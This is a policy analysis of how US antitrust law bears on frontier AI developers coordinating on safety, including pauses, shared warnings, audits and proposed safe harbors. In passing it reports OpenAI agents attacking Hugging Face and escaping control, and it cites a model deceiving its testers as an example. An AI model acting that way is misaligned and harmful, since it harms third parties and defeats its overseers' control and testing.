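OpenAI, Anthropic and Google talked about safety for weeks without an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said they did not need one to do so. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, they were also working on an industry standards body. Altman reportedly told employees that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. The companies would be unlikely to have held these talks and then discussed them in public if they thought the law forbade them. But Lehane was referring to talks about safety, so his remark does not show that OpenAI would feel free to sign a slowdown agreement.

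As of early December 2026, no US agency seems to have brought a case against AI developers for cooperating on safety. Legal 500's quarterly review of technology antitrust mentions a new lawsuit over the alleged slowdown, but that is the subscribers' private suit. The absence of government cases is weak evidence that the law is harmless, because companies that fear prosecution avoid the agreements that agencies would prosecute.

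It is more telling that no developer had asked the Justice Department for a meeting by mid-September, when Stanley Woodward offered one. A company with a specific plan and only legal doubts about it would have had good reason to ask. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If he is right, some may be avoiding lawful cooperation because they misread the law, and guidance could correct that.

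### The pauses and promises of 2026

In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was evidently worried about falling behind. Antitrust law cannot directly explain the change, because a company may keep such a promise without an agreement with its rivals. The law may still have mattered indirectly, since a company that could bind its rivals to pause too would have less to fear from pausing.

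Anthropic held back one of its models, Mythos, from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Holland & Knight write that the company then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI paused training again in September after another escape. Both companies were responding to dangers in their own models, so neither needed a rival to promise to do the same.

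On September 12, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. Each company made its own promise without conditions, as a careful lawyer would have recommended. But the companies had little reason to sign a joint agreement anyway, because evaluators can do useful work at one developer even if its rivals admit none.

Amodei also describes how safety practices can spread without an agreement. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. This may work for practices that attract staff, but it seems less likely to persuade a company to give up months of sales.

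On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists it among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. The reported terms resemble the auditor provision in clause E without the $500 million penalty, and they include no limit on releases or on the pace of development.

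Antitrust lawyers would have advised rivals against signing a document with such a limit. But Trump opposed a slowdown, so the companies could not have expected him to accept a limit regardless of legal advice. The accord is better evidence that competitors will sign a common text on safety if the government invites them, even though the invitation does not give them antitrust immunity.

Anthropic revealed another delay on November 30 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had planned to start the main training of its next top model in November but postponed it by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*). Smaller research projects continued. A few hours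 after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a separate statement proposing flexible limits on how far an AI system could surpass humans.

The subscribers' suit was pending when Amodei described Anthropic's actions as "voluntary and unilateral" in his November essay, so antitrust law probably influenced that wording. It is less likely to have influenced the delay itself. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's October 26 prospectus for its public share offering had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the model from theft.

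The same Tech Trenches essay reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later ones more capable, and that it wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. This suggests that Anthropic would wait roughly four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too.

An agreement among developers could in principle produce the longer wait, but antitrust law makes it risky. Amodei gives another reason for preferring a law in his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, where he says that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". An antitrust exemption would protect the companies that wanted to agree but would not make the others join.

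### What would still stop them without the legal risk

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If Anthropic alone released nothing for six months, all its models would be at least six months old, and models that old brought in less than a fifth of that quarter's revenue. Its customers would have less reason to leave if every leading developer waited, so the figure mainly explains why one company would not pause alone.

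A long joint pause would still be expensive. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that freely downloadable models are about four months behind closed ones. If the makers of downloadable models kept up their pace during a pause, they would catch up in about four months, and the pausing developers would then start losing customers even if none of them cheated. One of those makers, the Chinese company Moonshot, already offers a model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

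The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, beyond admitting evaluators. That is somewhat too strong, since the prospectus also disclosed the training delay. But he notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. A company that believes this would need very reliable evidence that its rivals had also slowed down.

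Evidence that a rival has paused is hard to get. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. It still believes that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates, but rivals would have to trust them. The American Conservative questions their independence, reporting that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to give up months of work if the assurance that Anthropic has stopped comes from a firm Anthropic pays.

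Governments are another obstacle. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. An American antitrust exemption would not bind Chinese developers. One reason Amodei himself gives for not stopping is that authoritarian states might build AI first.

### What happened after earlier protections

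Experience in other industries should show whether companies cooperate more once they have legal protection. According to Felstead, supporters of the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Companies have since notified the government of hundreds of joint ventures under the Act, which seems to support that argument.

However, companies had no such notices to file before 1984, so the filings cannot show that joint research increased. A company also has a reason to file for a project it would have started anyway, because the notice limits the damages it could owe. American computer and chip companies had already formed a large research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in 1982. The number of new notices fell after the mid-1990s, although the protection had not weakened, so other things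 must have affected how much companies cooperated.

Cybersecurity provides better evidence. The Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged in their 2014 statement, which Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes, that some companies might hesitate to share information about threats with competitors because of legal advice about antitrust. The agencies had no commercial interest in saying so, though they did not say how many companies had held back.

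The lapses of the 2015 cybersecurity Act in 2025 and 2026 might allow a more direct test, because researchers could compare how much the same companies shared with and without the antitrust exemption. But the Act also protects companies from other lawsuits over the information they share, so even a sharp drop during a lapse would not prove that fear of antitrust liability was the reason.

### Clauses A to D

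**Clause A.** Antitrust law has not prevented developers from sharing safety warnings, since the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to do so in 2025 without a new exemption. It may have made them more cautious about what they share. Developers may also dislike the compulsory part of clause A because it would make them report embarrassing failures to rivals.

Legal uncertainty is a more plausible obstacle to **clause B**. Anthropic's 2024 request concerned this general kind of safety coordination, and common tests would burden developers much less than a pause. If developers were close to agreeing on tests, clear guidance might be enough to persuade them. But the talks about a standards body suggest that the uncertainty has at most slowed them.

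There is almost no evidence that antitrust law has prevented clause C. Any developer may reserve 15 percent of its research compute for safety on its own. In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, and it did not need an antitrust exemption to keep that promise. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that year and complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Felstead recounts.

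The law is most likely to matter for **Clause D**, which creates the greatest legal exposure and covers the kind of slowdown for which companies have reportedly sought protection. But developers would also lose the most sales under this clause and need the most trust to agree to it. If Congress exempted it, they might agree to hold back a dangerous model for a few weeks while they repaired it, but they would be much less likely to agree to a year's delay, since freely downloadable models might catch up in four months.

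## Proposed safe harbors and the case against them

Antitrust law threatens clause D more than any other clause, but most published proposals for new protection cover warnings and joint research, which are already fairly safe. Some of these proposals need only a statement from the antitrust agencies, while others need an act of Congress.

### Guidance with an AI safety zone

Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC replace the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in 2024 and add a safe harbor for joint research on AI safety. If the agencies don't want to go that far, they could promise to judge such research under the rule of reason, or issue a short joint statement like the one on cybersecurity. He acknowledges that the old safety zones would probably not help frontier developers. A new zone would have to depend on what the companies do together rather than on their size.

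Such a zone could cover the redrafted clause A and the joint design of the tests in clause B. It could not make clause D lawful, and customers and states could still sue over any of the clauses.

One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel also warned that if the agencies let safety justify a loss of competition, other companies would ask them to accept other social and economic goals as justifications too. The agencies could avoid this by limiting the safe harbor to cooperation that doesn't reduce competition. For example, published tests help buyers compare models, and a developer that is warned about a flaw can still release whatever it likes.

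Companies might abuse the zone by attaching launch plans to their safety reports, but the agencies could respond quickly because they can amend guidance without Congress. The same expert counted this as an advantage over a statute. Being easy to amend also makes guidance less dependable, since a developer planning a five-year joint laboratory would have to expect at least one change of administration, and the new one could change the guidance again.

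### A haven for research

*Safety Haven* (Duus, 2024), a prize-winning project from a course on AI governance, proposes a "safe haven" for companies that work together on AI safety research. Duus presents the idea as exploratory and leaves the best design to further research. The haven would cover a joint laboratory, the design of the tests in clause B and probably some exchange of findings under clause A. It would not cover clauses C and D, which restrict each company's own research and sales.

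Duus argues that many good-faith collaborations "would likely run afoul of antitrust regulators". Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most of them, including joint testing and incident sharing. Felstead has the better argument, because the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. A safe harbor would add little unless it also barred lawsuits.

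The haven would also be easy to abuse, because Duus would admit any research that contributes to the safe and beneficial development of AI. Research that makes models follow instructions more reliably fits that description but also makes them easier to sell. Four rivals could move much of their ordinary product development into the haven and stop competing on it. A list of eligible subjects, such as tests for hacking or biological capabilities, would be harder to exploit.

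### Pauses under an amended research statute

Felstead's boldest proposal would protect a version of clause D. The Research and Production Act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, and he wants Congress to make an exception for pauses in development. Members would have to agree on a pause through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process" and link it to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability.

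Suppose the four developers run a joint laboratory, and its tests show that one of their models can take over other computers. Under the amended Act, they could agree to hold the model back for eight weeks while the laboratory studied the problem, and a court would have to judge the pause under the rule of reason. If they had notified the government and then lost in court, they would owe only the customers' actual loss. In the earlier example of a six-month delay, that would be $600 million instead of $1.8 billion.

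But the developers might well lose. The Act requires courts to consider factors "affecting competition", and after *Professional Engineers* a lower risk to the public is not obviously one of them. Felstead's amendment would exempt the developers from the per se rule, but their justification would still be as weak as before. To strengthen it, Congress would also have to let courts count the harm a pause prevents, including harm to people who are not customers.

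The exception would also have to cover both production and marketing, because the Act excludes them separately and Clause D arguably limits both. Felstead points out that the Act guarantees the rule of reason only to companies that make or perform a contract. Executives who agreed on a pause in an emergency phone call might not be covered.

A developer that has fallen behind could abuse the exception. If it needs two more months to match a rival's new model, an eight-week delay of that model would keep it from losing customers in the meantime. Its engineers at the laboratory would have a motive to treat a borderline test result as a failure. Felstead proposes defining the triggers narrowly to address this. The laboratory could also employ testers who work for none of the members.

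### An exemption for warnings

Felstead favors protecting information sharing with a statute modeled on the antitrust exemption in the 2015 cybersecurity Act. By May 2025 the Law Reform Institute had drafted one, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. Under the draft, companies would not violate antitrust law by exchanging "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. The draft could protect reports under clause A that the 2015 Act probably does not cover, such as a warning that a model deceives its testers.

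Under the institute's proposal, customers could not claim damages for a warning sent in good faith. The Justice Department and the FTC could still seek an injunction against conduct that would have been illegal without the exemption, such as an exchange that had become a cover for collusion. That division is sensible, although a hostile administration could also use the power against a useful exchange.

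The word "assistance" could be read too broadly. A company that lends a rival two engineers to repair a flaw is plainly assisting, but a company might also claim that it assisted by postponing its own model until the rival had finished the repair. If a court agreed, an exemption meant for warnings would also cover joint delays. Congress could reduce this risk by copying the limits in the 2015 Act, under which price fixing and exchanges about future competitive planning remain illegal.

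### The attempt to use the defense bill

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, so members often try to attach other proposals to it. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier that year. According to the Congressional Record, Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) filed an amendment to the Senate's defense bill on July 13. The amendment was probably a version of the exemption, because they put forward a separate bill on the subject ten days later.

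wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing* (2026) lists Schiff as sponsor of that bill, S. 5105, and Banks as cosponsor. A House bill with the same title appeared the same day, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026). The titles refer to sharing "frontier model risks", a phrase that also appears in the name of the Law Reform Institute's draft, so the bills may derive from it. On the evidence of the titles, they would help with clause A but not with a promise to hold back a model.

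The defense bill stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. MeriTalk reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed on July 14, with 50 in favor and 46 against. Democrats opposed it, and their leader cited President Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's funding level. Congress had not finished the bill as of December 1. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes AI proposals that are candidates for the bill, but they concern chip exports. If the final text omits the exemption, its sponsors will have to start again in January, because S. 5105 and its House counterpart lapse when the current Congress ends.

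The senators were working on this exemption before Amodei published his essay in September, so it was not a response to his call for a slowdown.

### Talks with an official in the room

Amodei also suggested government mediation, and the federal government has already taken some steps toward it. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The review could begin up to 30 days before a model's release to "trusted partners". By July 1 the White House was in "advanced talks" with frontier companies about voluntary standards for new releases, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

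When four developers each submit their models to the government, they make no promises to one another. If they agree with one another that nobody will release a model before September, an official's presence gives them no antitrust immunity unless they follow a procedure such as section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Supervised talks can therefore cover any of the five clauses, but supervision alone does not protect the developers from antitrust liability. Supervision can still provide useful evidence, because an official who chairs the meetings and keeps minutes could later confirm that nobody discussed prices.

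Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, but they still want safety talks. They propose a structure the talks could follow until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

The government could abuse such talks as well. It regulates the companies and buys from them, so it could press one developer to accept terms that suit another. Publishing the minutes and giving smaller developers seats would make this harder.

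| Proposal | Clauses it would help | Effect on private and state suits |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | A, and the design of tests in B | None, though a judge may find it persuasive |
| Duus's research haven | The design of tests in B, and some of A | Depends on the design |
| Felstead's amendment | D, if it serves a joint venture and responds to a specific danger | Rule of reason, and single damages after notice |
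| Law Reform Institute's draft | A | Bars federal antitrust claims, except injunctions sought by the agencies |
| Supervised talks | None directly | None |

### A law that imposes the floor

If Congress required every frontier developer to test its models and hold back those that failed, the companies would not need an agreement among themselves to do so. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this to any exemption because the expert thought the major developers had shown that their own incentives do not lead them to protect the public.

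In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The order did roughly what clause D would do, without a promise from any rival. But members of both parties demanded to know its legal basis, and a technology company sued. A statute could set out in advance when the government may act.

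Two proposals would create a safe harbor. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in the summer of 2026. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. The table draws on the summaries in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

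| Clause | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A: incident reports | Required | Required for major incidents, to the Commerce Department |
| B: tests | Ongoing safety assessments | Tests for serious risks, with public reports on new models |
| C: 15 percent for safety | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| D: holding back models | The commerce secretary may suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Department may ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model |
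| E: outside auditor | Independent audits | Regular reviews by registered evaluators |

Under Anthropic's draft, the risk must be foreseeable and near-term, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Clause D is much broader, since it covers any failed test.

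Neither proposal appears to contain an antitrust clause, and neither law firm mentions one. When a regulatory statute doesn't address antitrust, American courts usually assume that antitrust law still applies unless the two clearly conflict. The Supreme Court found such a conflict in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), a case about banks that sold newly issued shares under close supervision by securities regulators. Developers that obeyed a suspension order would be safe from antitrust liability, but four developers that jointly held back a model a week before the order would face the same legal risk as they do today.

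Even under a mandate, developers would need to cooperate in some ways. If a developer reports a flaw only to the government, its rivals will not learn of it until an official passes on the warning. Regulators will probably also want developers' help to write good tests. An exemption for warnings, along with guidance on joint testing, would therefore still be useful.

Fines alone might not enforce the floor, and the power to suspend a model matters far more. An earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan set penalties of up to $1 million a day. At that rate, fines would take 500 days to reach the $500 million penalty in clause E, so a developer that expected to earn $600 million from a failed model might choose to pay.

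Critics attacked Anthropic's draft over that power. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The draft bars every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and the department would need a judge's order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic then said it would revise the text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

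The draft also leaves out the coordinated pacing that Amodei had called for a month earlier. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that some ideas, including those on pacing, were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models, and she might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted another bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Senator Bernie Sanders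 and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a statutory pacing rule that would pause advanced development until the government establishes an agency to protect the public from AI risks.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes most bills need. Trump opposes a slowdown and can veto whatever passes.

### The dispute over an exemption

The Trump administration has called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against new competitors, Law360 reports. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has similarly urged suspicion of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

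This objection is stronger against some clauses than others. Expensive common tests can keep newcomers out. A voluntary pause helps companies outside the agreement by giving them time to catch up. An exemption for warnings creates no barrier as long as outsiders receive the warnings too. The objection is most convincing if the large developers pause together and then persuade Congress to make everyone else pause on terms the large developers wrote.

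Other critics, such as The American Conservative, call Amodei's plan a cartel. A joint pause could be profitable, since each developer could keep selling its current models while spending less on new ones, and customers would have few better models to switch to. The developers' good intentions do not answer this objection, but Congress could remove some of the profit by requiring each pausing developer to use the computing power it saves to fix the safety problem that caused the pause.

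Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the antitrust division, opposes an exemption because he thinks the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. Felstead partly agrees, and doubts that most safety collaboration breaks the law, but he argues that developers may avoid lawful cooperation if they fear an investigation. The two positions are close on clauses A and B, where clear guidance might satisfy both men. They are further apart on clause D, which current law probably forbids as written.

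The Chamber's panel shows a similar pattern. Its November 2026 article quotes seven experts' answers to a question about rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Four wanted guidance but no exemption, two rejected an exemption and did not ask for guidance, and one would accept either guidance or an exemption. Because the Chamber chose the panel, the count is weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers in general think, but the experts' reasons deserve a reply.

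One expert cited a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The boiler and conduit cases support this, but they also show that courts can punish the abuse of a standards process while leaving honest standards alone. An exemption could still let courts do this by protecting only groups that follow fair procedures.

Another expert feared that Congress would write a rule that technology would soon make obsolete. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the exemption an end date and letting an agency update the exemption's list of dangers. But an exemption with an end date can lapse before Congress renews it, as the 2015 cybersecurity act did repeatedly.

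One expert who preferred a review letter to an exemption also wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better". That doubt also weakens the case for guidance, because its quality depends on the agencies that write it.

### What a safe harbor would have to specify

A safe harbor should cover specific dangers rather than "safety" in general. The list in Anthropic's draft bill, which includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control, is a starting point. The safe harbor should also specify what remains illegal, including any agreement on prices or customers. Even with a broad American exemption, Article 101 would still apply to sales in Europe.

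The trigger determines how often safe models would be delayed. Suppose the four developers together release 12 major models a year, all safe, and the agreed test wrongly fails 5 percent of safe models. They can expect 0.6 false alarms a year, or one every 20 months. Each false alarm would delay one developer under clause D, and would also stop similar work at the other three under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme. A repeat test by a second evaluator would prevent many of these mistakes, and neither evaluator should work for a company that would gain from the delay.

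A drafter could limit a pause to eight weeks with one renewal. The 16-week total is slightly less than the four months by which freely downloadable models reportedly trail the leaders. A longer pause would hurt customers more and might add little safety, since outsiders could release similar models anyway. If the statute expires, it should continue to protect what companies did while it was in force.

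Supervision has to be quick enough for an emergency. An official could approve a short pause within days and require full evidence before any renewal. Felstead suggests that future research look at Australia, where the competition authority can exempt a whole class of agreements, for instance because their public benefits outweigh the harm. An American agency with that power could consider the risk to people outside the agreement, which courts cannot do in an ordinary antitrust case under *Professional Engineers*. The agency would need technical staff as well as lawyers.

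Outsiders should be able to join on the same terms as the founders, receive urgent warnings without joining, and use the tests at cost. The safe harbor should not protect members that press cloud companies or customers not to deal with outsiders. A reckless company could still stay out, and only a mandate would prevent that.

The hardest choice is how far to protect developers from private and state suits. The threat of those suits is the main deterrent to honest agreements, but it is also the main check on dishonest ones if the agencies are passive. Even if the law limited plaintiffs to single damages, the damages for a long delay might still deter the four developers from agreeing to one. Full immunity would leave customers with no remedy for a pause whose real purpose was profit. A compromise would bar claims over a pause that met every condition of the safe harbor and allow triple damages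 for one that did not. Congress would also have to override state antitrust law to the same extent, as it largely did for cybersecurity in 2015, or a state attorney general could sue over a pause that federal law allowed.
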